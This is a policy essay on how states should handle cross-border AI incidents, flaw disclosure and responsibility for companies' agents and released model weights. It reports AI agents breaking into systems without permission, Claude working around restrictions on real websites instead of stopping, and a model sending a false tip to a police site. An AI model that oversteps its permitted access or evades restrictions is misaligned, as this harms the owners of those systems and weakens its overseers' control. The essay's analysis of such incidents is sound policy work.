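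The portal held health statistics, so the breach would probably not have met Bessent's national-security standard. Yet a head of government raised it at the United Nations. Governments evidently want to hear about some events that don't justify an emergency call.

### False tips and other unintended actions

On 9 October, Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

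In July, the small model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam and called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable" (*Fortune*, *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026).

This was an AI incident under the broad definition, because a false tip could have wasted detectives' time or cast suspicion on an innocent person. It would be a weak reason for an urgent call to an official in Beijing, even if the website had belonged to the Shanghai police. But it would be a mistake to set the threshold for such calls by how capable the model is. Haiku is one of Anthropic's weaker models, and a weak model with access to the wrong system could do more damage than a strong one on a public website.

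### A criminal with an open-weight model

Suppose a gang in a third country downloads GLM-5.3, rents servers in Singapore, and uses the model to lock the patient records of a hospital in Ohio. The hospital finds out within minutes, and the US government probably finds out the same day. Neither Zhipu, which made the model, nor the Chinese government knows that anyone used it.

If each government has to report incidents that involve its own models, China has failed to report one it could only have learned about from the news. A duty to report what a government cannot know is useless in an emergency. A message asking the authorities in Singapore to cut off the servers and keep the records on them would help the hospital more. Washington might still like the reporting rule. Lawder and Chiacu report that Bessent said in November that attackers were using "dangerous" Chinese models.

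Bessent told Axios that the Chinese model Kimi had sent sensitive Chinese data to Anthropic. This case raises the same difficulty because, by his account, a Chinese model harmed China and an American company had the evidence. The duty to warn should therefore fall on whichever government has the information or can stop the event, wherever the model comes from.

### An intelligence service that uses a model on purpose

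Anthropic spent about ten days investigating the 2025 espionage campaign that it attributed to a Chinese state-backed group. It said it alerted victims and worked with the authorities during that time.

It is better to define an incident by what happened to the victim and to let the victim's government start the conversation. No government will use a hotline to report its own spying, which is a reason to leave deliberate attacks out of the definition, as Bessent's list of risks seems to do. But a government that suspected an attack would then have no agreed right to call when it most needed an answer.

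An AI incident between states is an event in which an AI system does something on another country's computers without the owner's permission, and the actual or narrowly avoided harm is serious enough that the other country's government would need to act. The user's motive makes no difference. Events that threaten critical infrastructure or military systems call for an urgent alert within hours, while lesser intrusions into government systems need only a routine notice within days.

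| Case | Cause | Crossed a border | Notice between states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | Accident | No | None |
| Medicare portal | Accident | Yes | Routine, from the United States |
| Philadelphia police website | Accident | No | None |
| Ohio hospital (invented) | Misuse | Yes | Urgent, from the United States to Singapore |
| Espionage campaign of 2025 | State attack, according to Anthropic | Yes | A question from the victims' governments |

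Some cases will still be hard to classify. For example, if three AI agents read an ally's unpublished trade statistics, it is unclear whether its government "would need to act". The two sides would have to settle such cases with a list of examples.

### Accident, misuse and state attack

An incident is an accident if nobody intended the intrusion, misuse if a person or group without a government's backing directed the model to cause harm, and a state attack if a government directed the model. An event can fit more than one category. For example, a spy agency might send an AI agent to copy files, and the agent might stop a pump on its own, so the spying would be deliberate but the damage accidental.

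The victim of an attack sees network addresses, commands and tools, but can't determine the motive from them. Anyone can rent a server in another country, and the operators in the 2025 campaign relied mostly on free hacking tools that criminals also use. Size used to be a clue, because a large coordinated attack required a large organization, but about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face without anyone having ordered it.

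The best evidence of intent is the instruction somebody gave the agent, and the developer or the attacker holds that record. Nobody in Canberra could have worked out from the portal's records that the intruder was researching medical spending. According to Martin, neither OpenAI nor the Australian government had released the agent's activity logs by late September. When an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, no outside company has a log.

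A victim's first guess about an incident is therefore likely to depend on its relations with the other state. Australia trusts the United States, and once OpenAI had explained itself, Albanese complained about slowness, not espionage. China would have had much less reason to believe the same explanation. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria, a technical event could look like an attack.

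### Six hours at a grid operator

In a hypothetical case, a regional grid operator discovers that AI agents running on servers in a rival country have gained access to its office network. Its engineers think the agents need about six hours to reach the computers that open and close circuit breakers.

The operator should disconnect the control computers from the office network and send people to the substations within the first hour. This is expensive, but it is the right thing to do whoever is responsible, and the operator can do it without help from diplomats.

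The government must decide whether to treat the intrusion as an attack. It could disable the foreign servers, put its forces on alert or publicly accuse the rival, but any of these could be disastrous if the intrusion came from a company's runaway test. Suppose officials initially estimate a 30 percent chance of an accident, a 40 percent chance of a criminal attack and a 30 percent chance of a state attack.

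They call the rival government, which says that it has nothing to do with the agents. That is worth almost nothing, since it would say so in all three cases. They then ask it to shut the servers down within an hour. Suppose the agents would stop in time with a probability of 80 percent after an accident, 40 percent if criminals are responsible (the police have to find the hosting company first) and 10 percent in a state attack. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of what the officials then observe, and rescaling so that the results add up to 100, gives:

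| | Accident | Criminals | State attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the call | 30% | 40% | 30% |
| The agents stop within an hour | 56% | 37% | 7% |
| The agents continue | 11% | 42% | 47% |

The figures are made up, but they show why a request whose result the caller can check is more useful than a denial. They also show that silence proves little. Even if the agents continue, it is slightly more likely than not that the rival government isn't responsible, so silence is a poor basis for retaliation.

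An attacker who knew about this reasoning might stop to look innocent. If the chance of that were 60 percent instead of 10, the officials' estimate of the chance of a state attack would return to roughly 31 percent, and they would have learned nothing about the culprit. Even then, the agents would be gone and the power would still be on.

### What a notification channel needs

The channel needs a threshold, and the two levels above would work. The urgent level has to cover suspected incidents, because a government that waits for proof will miss the six hours. But if the threshold were so low that every odd request from a foreign server led to an alert, the people on duty would soon stop taking alerts seriously.

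A channel between states also needs someone to answer it at any hour. OpenAI's email lay unread for almost 36 hours in an inbox that staff checked once a day. Beijing is 12 or 13 hours ahead of Washington, so a call between them will nearly always come at night for one side. Treasury officials negotiated the channel with China, but a finance ministry is an odd place to call at night about circuit breakers. A cyber agency with a round-the-clock operations center would be better, provided that its duty officer can quickly reach somebody with the power to shut off a server.

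A reporting deadline should run from when a company or government has good reason to think an incident has happened. Two hours for an urgent alert and three days for a routine notice seem reasonable. Under the three-day rule, Australia would have heard about the Medicare breach by about 15 August, 26 days earlier than it did. But no deadline would have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI noticed the breach. To notice sooner, developers have to watch their agents while they run, instead of reviewing the records afterwards.

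The first message can be short:

- which system the agents reached, and when;
- whether they are still active;
- whether the sender can stop them;
- what somebody had asked them to do, if the sender knows;
- the name and number of a technical person.

OpenAI's email was late, but it was a fairly good example. In it, the company explained what the agent had read and created, said it had found no evidence of access to patient records, and offered a briefing.

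The hardest part is protecting against spying and bluffing. An officer who calls to ask, "Is this your power company's server?" may be trying to map the other country's grid. The receiving side should be free to thank the caller and confirm nothing. Details of the flaw can go straight from the developer's engineers to the victim's. This offers limited privacy in China, where companies have since 2021 had to report flaws in their products to the government within 48 hours.

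A government could bluff by calling an attack an accident to gain time. The rules should therefore state that an alert never obliges the victim to delay its defense. They should also call for actions the victim can verify, such as stopping the agents and later handing over logs.

### Earlier hotlines

Berkowitz notes that some people have compared the new channel to the Cold War's "red telephone," which was actually a direct teletype line. Washington and Moscow opened it in August 1963, after messages between them had taken hours to send, decode and translate during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962. They chose written text because a leader who hears a bad translation over the phone may answer too fast. Operators tested the line every hour.

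In June 1967, during the Arab–Israeli war, Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that American aircraft were on their way to help the ship, before Soviet commanders could draw another conclusion. An AI channel should serve a very similar purpose, letting one state explain an alarming action that the other is about to see anyway.

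A less famous agreement from 1971 is an even better model. The United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately of any accidental, unauthorized or unexplained incident that might lead to the detonation of a nuclear weapon. Because the promise covered unexplained incidents, neither side had to know the cause before notifying the other. American and Chinese negotiators could copy this wording almost unchanged.

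The closest precedent in subject matter is the set of communication links that Barack Obama and Vladimir Putin agreed on in June 2013. Technical teams would exchange data on malicious software, the nuclear risk centers would pass on urgent questions about cyber incidents, and senior security officials would have a direct phone line. In October 2016, the Obama administration used the nuclear centers' link to warn Moscow about interference in the presidential election. Russia received the message but continued to deny any role. A hotline lets a state complain about a deliberate operation but gives the other side no reason to stop it.

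The difficulty with China has been getting an answer at all. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, the US ambassador could not get senior Chinese officials on the phone for many hours. In February 2023 the American military shot down a Chinese balloon, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked at once for a call with his counterpart. Beijing refused, although the two militaries had had a telephone link since 2008. Its defense ministry said the United States had not created the right atmosphere.

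Chinese officials have sometimes compared crisis hotlines to a seat belt that encourages a driver to speed. They think American forces would take more risks near China's coast if they could always explain themselves afterwards. The argument is weaker for AI accidents, which neither government wants and could start in either country. But Chinese officials would soon raise it again if a call was about an American intelligence operation.

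In 2015 Obama and Xi also agreed to set up a hotline for cybercrime cases and hold regular ministerial meetings. The meetings lapsed within a few years, and the hotline never became important. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking, and these precedents support that argument. The teletype line was tested every hour, while the lines to China were mostly kept for crises.

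Military contacts between China and the United States have been better lately. The two countries' working group on crisis communication met in Washington on 2 and 3 November 2026, according to Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S.* (2026). Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reported that naval officers met later that month to review how both sides had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air. AI specialists could hold a similar yearly review, starting with a case that embarrasses neither country much, such as the Medicare portal.

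### Objections to an incident channel

A government or company that keeps quiet about an accident will often avoid any consequences. Australia had apparently not noticed the intrusion in June and might never have learned of it if OpenAI had not disclosed it. OpenAI then faced a parliamentary inquiry and a rebuke from a prime minister. Other governments and companies could conclude that they are better off not disclosing accidents.

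A government that stays silent about an incident risks the victim finding out, and a victim who finds hidden agents in a power grid will assume the worst. In urgent incidents, where the agents are still active and may soon cause visible damage, the sender therefore usually benefits from speaking first. The objection mostly holds for routine incidents, but the two governments could weaken it by agreeing that a notice is not an admission of legal responsibility, and by reacting more mildly to accidents that the other side reports promptly.

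Others worry that reports reveal weaknesses. An American alert about a Chinese power company would reveal to Beijing what an American model can do, and the Chinese reply might reveal to Washington which systems matter. A short first message limits this, because neither side has to name the model or describe the exploit. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with non-sensitive technical information, though he warns that distrust could hinder even that. Some information will still leak. Governments accepted this with nuclear accidents, where an alert would have revealed a good deal about the state of their weapons.

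The new channel is least prepared for the objection that companies know about incidents before governments do. OpenAI had the records of the Hugging Face and Medicare break-ins, and Anthropic had those of Claude's false tip. The US government can't warn China about an incident that a company has not reported to it or has not noticed.

American law does little to close this gap. Bessent told Axios that the government's reviews of models were voluntary and that people at the labs had to accept responsibility. California requires developers of frontier models to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days, but its law defines the term mainly by death, injury or a greater risk of catastrophe. An intrusion into a foreign statistics portal would probably not qualify, and a 15-day deadline is too long for a grid operator that has six hours to act.

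The Americans seem to have recognized part of the problem. According to Stanciuc, Nikkei reported before the September talks that they planned to ask AI companies in both countries to share information about threats. Neither government's published text includes this. A simple domestic rule would do more than another clause in a summit document. It would require a developer whose agents get into a foreign system without permission to call its own government the same day. Either country could adopt it on its own.

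## Proposed international rules on attacks, disclosure and responsibility

States have tried to agree in advance on what they may attack, what they should disclose and whom they should restrain. In 2015, a group that included experts from the United States, China and Russia wrote 11 voluntary norms that touch on all three.

### Attacks on critical infrastructure

Under one norm, a state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity "contrary to its obligations under international law that intentionally damages critical infrastructure" or impairs its services to the public. American officials promoted this as a peacetime rule because the law of war covers attacks during armed conflict, but the norm doesn't contain the word "peacetime." The norm is also somewhat circular, because a government that considers its attack lawful can argue that the norm doesn't apply.

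On 23 December 2015, the UN General Assembly called on all members to be guided by the norms. Hackers caused the blackout in Ukraine the same day. In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six Russian military intelligence officers over a campaign that included this attack and NotPetya. Russia denied involvement.

More often, states seem to stop short of damage. In February 2024 American agencies and their Five Eyes partners reported that a Chinese state group, Volt Typhoon, had kept hidden access to some American infrastructure networks for at least five years, apparently so it could disrupt them in a crisis. China denied it. In 2019 the *New York Times* reported that American operators had placed code inside Russia's power grid, which Trump denied.

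Suppose a foreign intelligence service gets a copy of the water utility's flawed remote-access program and has a model search it in its own laboratory. The norm doesn't cover this, because nothing has happened to the utility. Then an officer uses the missing check to log in, copies a map of the pumps and leaves a hidden account for later. The norm probably doesn't cover this either, since the pumps still work. France considers such an intrusion a possible violation of sovereignty, but Britain has said that it sees no separate rule of sovereignty in cyberspace. The norm clearly applies only if the officer stops the pumps.

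AI makes this gap more important because searching a rival's software in a laboratory used to take a team of specialists and now costs a few thousand dollars. The word "intentionally" also limits the norm. An AI agent told to copy the map might restart a controller by mistake, and the norm would not cover the resulting damage.

Banning the search for vulnerabilities would be a mistake. A British laboratory that looks for flaws in a Siemens controller to protect British waterworks also learns how to attack Chinese ones that use the same controller, and outsiders can't tell whether the work is meant for defence or attack. A better rule would forbid states to leave hidden access in the systems that run water, power and hospitals. Victims could partly check compliance, because they sometimes find the hidden accounts, and models will probably help them find more. But governments value such access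 as a deterrent, so a rule covering only hospitals would be a more realistic start.

Identifying who carried out an attack takes much longer than noticing the damage. The American and British governments took almost eight months to blame Russia publicly for NotPetya, and the charges over the Ukrainian blackout came nearly five years after it.

### Disclosure of vulnerabilities

Under another norm, states should "encourage responsible reporting" of vulnerabilities and share information about remedies. The norm mainly concerns reporting by others and doesn't oblige a government to report the flaws that its own hackers find.

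The United States uses its Vulnerabilities Equities Process to decide whether to disclose those flaws. Under a 2017 charter, a board from about ten departments and agencies considers how many people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, and how useful the flaw is to intelligence agencies or the police. The government disclosed 39 flaws through the process in the 2023 fiscal year, including 10 that it had kept secret after an earlier review. It has not published how many it still keeps secret.

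Besides imposing the 48-hour reporting duty on companies, China's 2021 rules forbid people to give unpublished details of flaws to foreign organizations or individuals other than the product's maker. Late that year an engineer at Alibaba Cloud found a very serious flaw in Log4j, a free component used in a huge number of programs, and reported it to the American foundation that maintains Log4j, as the UN norm encourages. China's industry ministry then suspended a partnership with Alibaba Cloud for six months because the company had not promptly reported the flaw to the ministry.

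AI weakens the case for keeping flaws secret. In 2017 Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the research organization RAND studied more than 200 zero-days and their exploits. They estimated that outsiders discovered and disclosed about 5.7 percent of a typical stockpile in a year, so a government could expect to keep most of its secrets for a while. That estimate dates from a time when people did the searching. Now that anyone can download a model and use it to search the same code, a rival or a criminal is much more likely to find a flaw during the three years that the NSA keeps it secret.

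### A thousand flaws in a hundred countries

Suppose a developer's model finds 1,000 flaws in software that people use in 100 countries, and that specialists have confirmed all of them. Of these, 600 are in the products of large companies, 300 are in open-source components and 100 are in industrial equipment. A sensible order would be:

| Who hears | What they receive | When |
|---|---|---|
| The maker or maintainers of each product | Full details, the most dangerous flaws first | At once, in batches they can handle |
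| A coordinator such as CERT/CC | Full details of flaws that affect many makers or whose maker doesn't answer | At once for shared components, otherwise after about two weeks |
| Cloud hosts and other large operators | The finished patch, in confidence | A few days before publication |
| The cyber agencies of all 100 countries | The product, the severity and a temporary protection | On the same day as one another, a day or two before publication |
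| The public | The patch and an advisory, with technical details later | On publication |

The makers come first because only they can write most of the patches. Sending them everything at once wouldn't help. If the volunteers who maintain the open-source components can fix five flaws a week between them, fixing all 300 of theirs will take 60 weeks, so the order in which they receive them matters a great deal. The 100 industrial flaws should also go out early, because operators will take months to install those patches.

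Governments come late in this order because they can't patch a company's product and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely, though many governments would object that their hospitals are at risk. If each of 100 governments has a 99 percent chance of neither leaking the list nor using it, the chance that none of them does either is about 37 percent. With five recipients, it is 95 percent. An attacker could learn where to point a model even from a notice that only names the product, so the agencies should get a day or two of notice, not a month.

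National laws would disrupt this order of disclosure. If 50 of the 1,000 flaws are in Chinese products, Beijing will receive the details within about two days of the makers, long before most users have a patch. The developer can't avoid this, because only the makers can fix those products. For shared components, it can limit the damage by telling the maintainers first, then telling Chinese and American product makers at the same time once the patch is ready. An American developer should treat its own government the same way. The UN norm doesn't require that, and Anthropic's close work with Washington makes it doubtful that other countries would believe such a commitment.

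If the NSA had found the 1,000 flaws, they would go to the American review board. At the 2023 rate of 39 a year, disclosing them all would take more than 25 years. The board would need a default rule that flaws in widely used software go straight to the maker, and would review only the few that an agency asks to keep secret.

Outsiders can hardly check whether a government follows disclosure rules. A government can show which flaws it has disclosed, but not that it knows of no others. A published hash, like the ones Anthropic used in April, would later prove that an agency knew of a flaw on a certain date, but an agency that wanted to cheat would not publish one. An annual count of flaws disclosed and flaws kept would be modest progress, though readers would have to trust it.

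### Responsibility for companies' agents and released weights

States also agreed in 2015 that they should not "knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" involving information technology. The idea comes from a 1949 ruling by the International Court of Justice. In 1946, two British warships had struck mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Nobody had proved who laid the mines, but the court held Albania responsible because it watched that stretch of coast so closely that it must have known about them.

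Governments don't watch data centers as closely as Albania watched its coast. UN experts explained in 2021 that the norm doesn't expect a state to monitor everything on its territory. A state that learns of a harmful operation, for instance from the victim, should take reasonable steps within its capacity to stop it. This part of the norm can work. In January 2022 Russia's security service announced that it had arrested members of the ransomware gang REvil at Washington's request. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation ended.

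The norm fits a company's agents badly. There is no sign that the US government knew about the intrusion by OpenAI's agent into the Australian Medicare portal, so it apparently did not "knowingly allow" it. The intrusion would not normally count as an act of the United States either, because under the general law of state responsibility, a company's conduct belongs to the state only in special cases, such as when the company acts on the government's instructions or under its control. The US government's review of applications for Anthropic's most powerful tier probably does not amount to instructions or control, though a victim's lawyers would surely cite it.

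A standard based on what a government knows also gives it a reason not to ask. If American companies had to report runaway agents to the US government the same day, the government would know about them and have to act. A better rule would require every state to make its developers monitor their agents and report runaway ones the same day. Other states could check whether such a law exists and, after an incident, whether the company followed it.

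The norm places the duty to act on the wrong country when a model's weights have been released. In the invented case of the Ohio hospital, the duty falls on Singapore because the gang used its territory. The norm does not cover anything China did, although a Chinese company made the model and a Chinese rule could have delayed its release.

It would be unreasonable to hold China responsible for everything people do with a Chinese model they have downloaded, just as the United States isn't responsible for every crime people commit with an American operating system. A government could fairly take on a duty to make developers test a model's hacking skill before release, report the flaws it finds to the software's makers and give them time to issue patches. Compliance would be unusually easy to check, because any institute can download the weights and test them, as the British and American institutes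 did with Kimi K3. But that check comes after release, when nobody can take the weights back.

### The 2015 pledge on commercial hacking

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping pledged that their governments would not steal trade secrets for their countries' companies. American officials had signaled that they had sanctions ready if China refused to make the pledge. The agreement is the best evidence on whether the United States and China keep promises about hacking.

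In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that intrusions by the China-based groups it tracked had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. The decline, which supporters of the pledge often cite, began in mid-2014, more than a year before the pledge and soon after the United States charged five Chinese military officers with hacking. Xi was also reorganizing the armed forces, which ended some of their units' freelance hacking.

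Skeptics of the pledge had evidence from the start. CrowdStrike, another security company, said that hackers it linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after Xi and Obama announced the pledge, starting the very next day. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said that China had gone well beyond what the agreement allowed. The next month American prosecutors charged two men with a long campaign of commercial theft for China's Ministry of State Security. China denied the accusations.

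The pledge probably helped to prolong a decline that had other causes, and it had lost most of its effect within about three years. Its supporters can fairly say that private companies collected enough evidence for a public argument about compliance without any inspectors, but those companies could count only the intrusions they noticed. Many analysts believe that the hacking passed from easily detected military units to more careful civilian spies. If so, some of the apparent compliance was better concealment. AI agents would make compliance harder to judge, because a state could use them to run more operations through rented servers and ordinary criminal tools.

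### What a missile treaty can count

People who want rules for AI often use nuclear arms control as a model. At the Security Council in September, French Foreign Minister Jean-Noël Barrot said that the world must regulate AI "just as with the atom back then" (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, shows what similar rules for AI would require.

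| What verification needs | New START | Hacking with AI models |
|---|---|---|
| Something to count | No more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers on each side | Exploits are files that anyone can copy |
| A view from outside | Satellites can see silos, submarines in port and bombers | A laboratory searching for flaws looks like any other office |
| Inspection that leaves the weapon working | A missile still flies after an inspection | An inspector who sees an exploit can use it, or have the flaw patched |
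| A clear military purpose | A long-range missile has few other uses | Defenders and attackers can use the same model |
| Time to notice cheating | Building missiles takes months or years | Copying a model's weights takes hours |

Inspection is the worst of these problems. American inspectors could count missiles at Russian bases without making the missiles useless. But if a government showed a rival its exploits, the rival would fix the flaws they rely on, and there would be nothing left to limit. The fixes would help protect the water utility, but no intelligence service would agree to such an inspection.

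New START also shows that good verification isn't enough. Each side could inspect the other up to 18 times a year, but inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 because of the war in Ukraine, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

Some parts of AI are easier to inspect than exploits. Large data centers use a lot of electricity and contain chips that can be counted, so two governments might be able to check compliance with a limit on training the largest models. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed systems of evaluation and verification that would let states assess frontier models and check one another's commitments. Such systems could reveal whether a company had tested a model before release, but not whether an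 intelligence service was using it to get into a power grid.

### The UN's permanent cyber forum

The UN's Global Mechanism is the natural place to revise the 2015 norms. The working group that preceded it noted the need to keep AI systems safe and secure, according to IISD, which covers UN negotiations.

At the forum's organizational session in March, Iran and Russia wanted changes to the agenda while others supported the chair's plan, and the session ended without agreement, according to Digital Watch's *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*. Digital Watch's *First substantive session of the UN Global Mechanism on cybersecurity* lists the plan's five headings as threats, norms, international law, confidence-building and help for states with less capacity.

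The first full session took place from 20 to 24 July. The Russian delegation pressed for legally binding agreements, according to NAMIB's *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account from a Russian information-security association. Ukraine's blackout did not happen because a norm was voluntary, and a government can deny an attack just as easily under a binding treaty, even though the treaty would be formally stronger. Access Now, a digital-rights organization, asked the same session to protect critical infrastructure and address the security risks of AI, according to CADE's *Access Now urges UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security*.

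The forum decides by consensus. Global Partners Digital (2026), a group that follows these talks, warned in April that treating consensus as unanimity would slow progress and reduce ambition. Any state with an active hacking program could then block a stricter norm against hacking. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) scheduled meetings of the forum's thematic groups for 7 to 11 December. These groups could do something more useful that requires no new norms, such as agreeing on how to read "intentionally" when an AI agent causes the damage.

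### The Security Council meetings

France called a ministerial meeting of the Security Council on AI for 23 September. It was the Council's first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France argued that the Council should discuss the subject because AI makes dangerous expertise in hacking, biology and chemistry easier to obtain.

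Sam Altman of OpenAI made the proposal closest to a disclosure rule. He asked for secure channels through which governments, operators of critical infrastructure and technical experts could share new vulnerabilities and threats. In the case of the 1,000 flaws, such channels would work well for sending the short defensive notice but badly for sending full details to a hundred governments.

Amodei wanted to start with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Xinhua doesn't report that he suggested the obvious equivalent for hacking, a ban on attacking hospitals. Clément Delangue of Hugging Face proposed requiring companies to share the full records of what their agents did. After an incident like the one at his company, these records would help a victim establish responsibility. They can also contain working exploits, so the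 public should see them only after the patches are out.

Altman and Amodei also warned the Security Council that people could lose control of AI. British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband said governments could not ignore them "because they are right." Altman and Amodei were asking governments to restrain an industry in which they compete, and common rules might suit large companies that can afford to comply. But any company can already report a flaw to a software maker or monitor its own agents more closely without waiting for the Council to act.

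When UN Secretary-General António Guterres returned to the Council on 24 November, he called for common baselines for frontier AI, common methods of verifying risks and a multilateral framework with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). He also wanted companies to be accountable as makers of aircraft and medicines are. An aircraft maker can't sell a plane until an authority has certified it, so similar accountability for AI companies would go much further than the voluntary reviews that American companies now undergo.

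### The G20 and the Manchester Compact

The United States, which hosts this year's G20 summit, has asked the group not to govern AI, as Stan reported in September. Britain, which takes over the presidency in 2027, wants the group to govern it. Prime Minister Andy Burnham first presented Britain in September as an honest broker for a global agreement, according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026).

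On 30 November Burnham gave the plan a name and some content. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four guardrails for a "Manchester Compact":

- AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
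- AI serves science and medicine and stays out of the hands of "bad actors."

AISI is to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries.

The compact deals mainly with developers. It would support a rule on responsibility, because independent experts could check whether a company monitors its agents. The list doesn't mention states attacking one another's infrastructure or keeping flaws secret. Burnham was mostly worried about AI systems that improve themselves without human direction, but he also mentioned a recent attack on Britain's Department for Work and Pensions. He said the speed and nature of the attack suggested that AI tools were used, though the investigation was still under way.

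Britain is putting international agreement ahead of its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This order is questionable because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, so a British law on reporting incidents would immediately cover one of the leading developers and give Burnham an example to show other governments. Britain is taking this approach with cyberattacks, through a bill before Parliament that would make essential services such as energy and water companies report serious attacks within 24 hours.

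### The American objection

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the AI summit in New Delhi in February, "We totally reject global governance of AI." He argued that people would not benefit from AI if "bureaucracies and centralised control" governed it, according to AFP's *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance* (2026). The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) presents national sovereignty over AI as the alternative. In September Kratsios told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause AI or constrain it with new global structures, and that the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in the benefits.

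The objection is strongest where nobody can check compliance. If the United States and China both promised to disclose every flaw they found, a government that kept its word would give up its secrets while the other could cheat and keep its own. American officials also have some reason to fear that a global body would move too slowly for the technology, since the Global Mechanism could not agree on an agenda at its first session.

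But the objection doesn't apply to every rule. The United States accepted the 2015 norms, and its agreement with China on an incident channel created no global authority. A rule requiring states to make companies report their agents' intrusions would leave enforcement to each government. American appeals to sovereignty are also less persuasive to allies that lost access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June because of a US government order.

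### The Chinese case

China's ambassador to the UN, Fu Cong, argued for cooperation at the same Council meeting. According to Xinhua's summary of his speech, *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026), he said that AI is part of supply chains everywhere and that each country has the right to choose its own technology. In his view, exclusive "small circles" hurt developing countries and split technical standards, which creates security risks. He wanted better cross-border emergency response, joint action against terrorists and criminals who misuse AI, and a central role for the UN. He also promoted the World AI Cooperation Organization, a new intergovernmental body in Shanghai.

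China's argument is partly right. A gang that rents servers in three countries can be stopped only if all three governments cooperate, and developing countries have little say in a deal between the United States and its allies. But China would also benefit from the arrangement it proposes, since its open-weight models are the most likely choice for a country that can't get American ones.

China's own rules go against some of what Fu recommended, because limiting what researchers may tell foreigners about a flaw makes cross-border emergency response harder. China's draft export controls followed three weeks later and would restrict the deployment of some models abroad, although they exempt technology already public through open-source releases. At Shenzhen in November, Xi again asked for cooperation while Trump rejected global rules, but neither offered to disclose flaws.

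Russia's position at the Council differed from China's. Its deputy ambassador said that each state should decide on controls at home and that any dialogue should be inclusive and strictly between governments, according to 尚 and 谭 (2026), in *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*. On controls, this is close to the American view.

### What smaller states want

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches at the UN General Assembly in September, up from five speeches four years earlier. The main concerns were control, accountability and fair access, according to a UN summary cited by the Center on International Cooperation. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) describes the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which governments held in Geneva in July and which gives every country a voice.

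A week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Chile's delegate to the cyber forum's organizational session spoke about AI, automated cyber operations and attackers who exploit vulnerabilities on a large scale, according to the transcript of the United Nations' *First Organizational Session of the new Global Mechanism*. Latin American governments have reason to worry. In May 2022 Costa Rica declared a national emergency after the ransomware gang Conti crippled its finance ministry and other agencies without needing AI.

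Most smaller states would gain from all three rules. They have few hacking programs to give up, they seldom hear about flaws early, and they depend on larger countries to stop gangs and companies from attacking them. The rule on responsibility would also cost them money, because a small country with many rented servers would need staff available at any hour to find and shut down one used in an attack. Such a country could fairly ask richer states to pay for training those staff.

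Chile and Costa Rica face a difficult choice of forum. Both have a seat in the UN, but so do all the states that can block a decision. The G20 is smaller and may move faster, but neither country is a member, so they have no vote on a Manchester Compact. They could still ask Britain to have AISI send every national cyber agency the same defensive notice on the same day, which needs no treaty.
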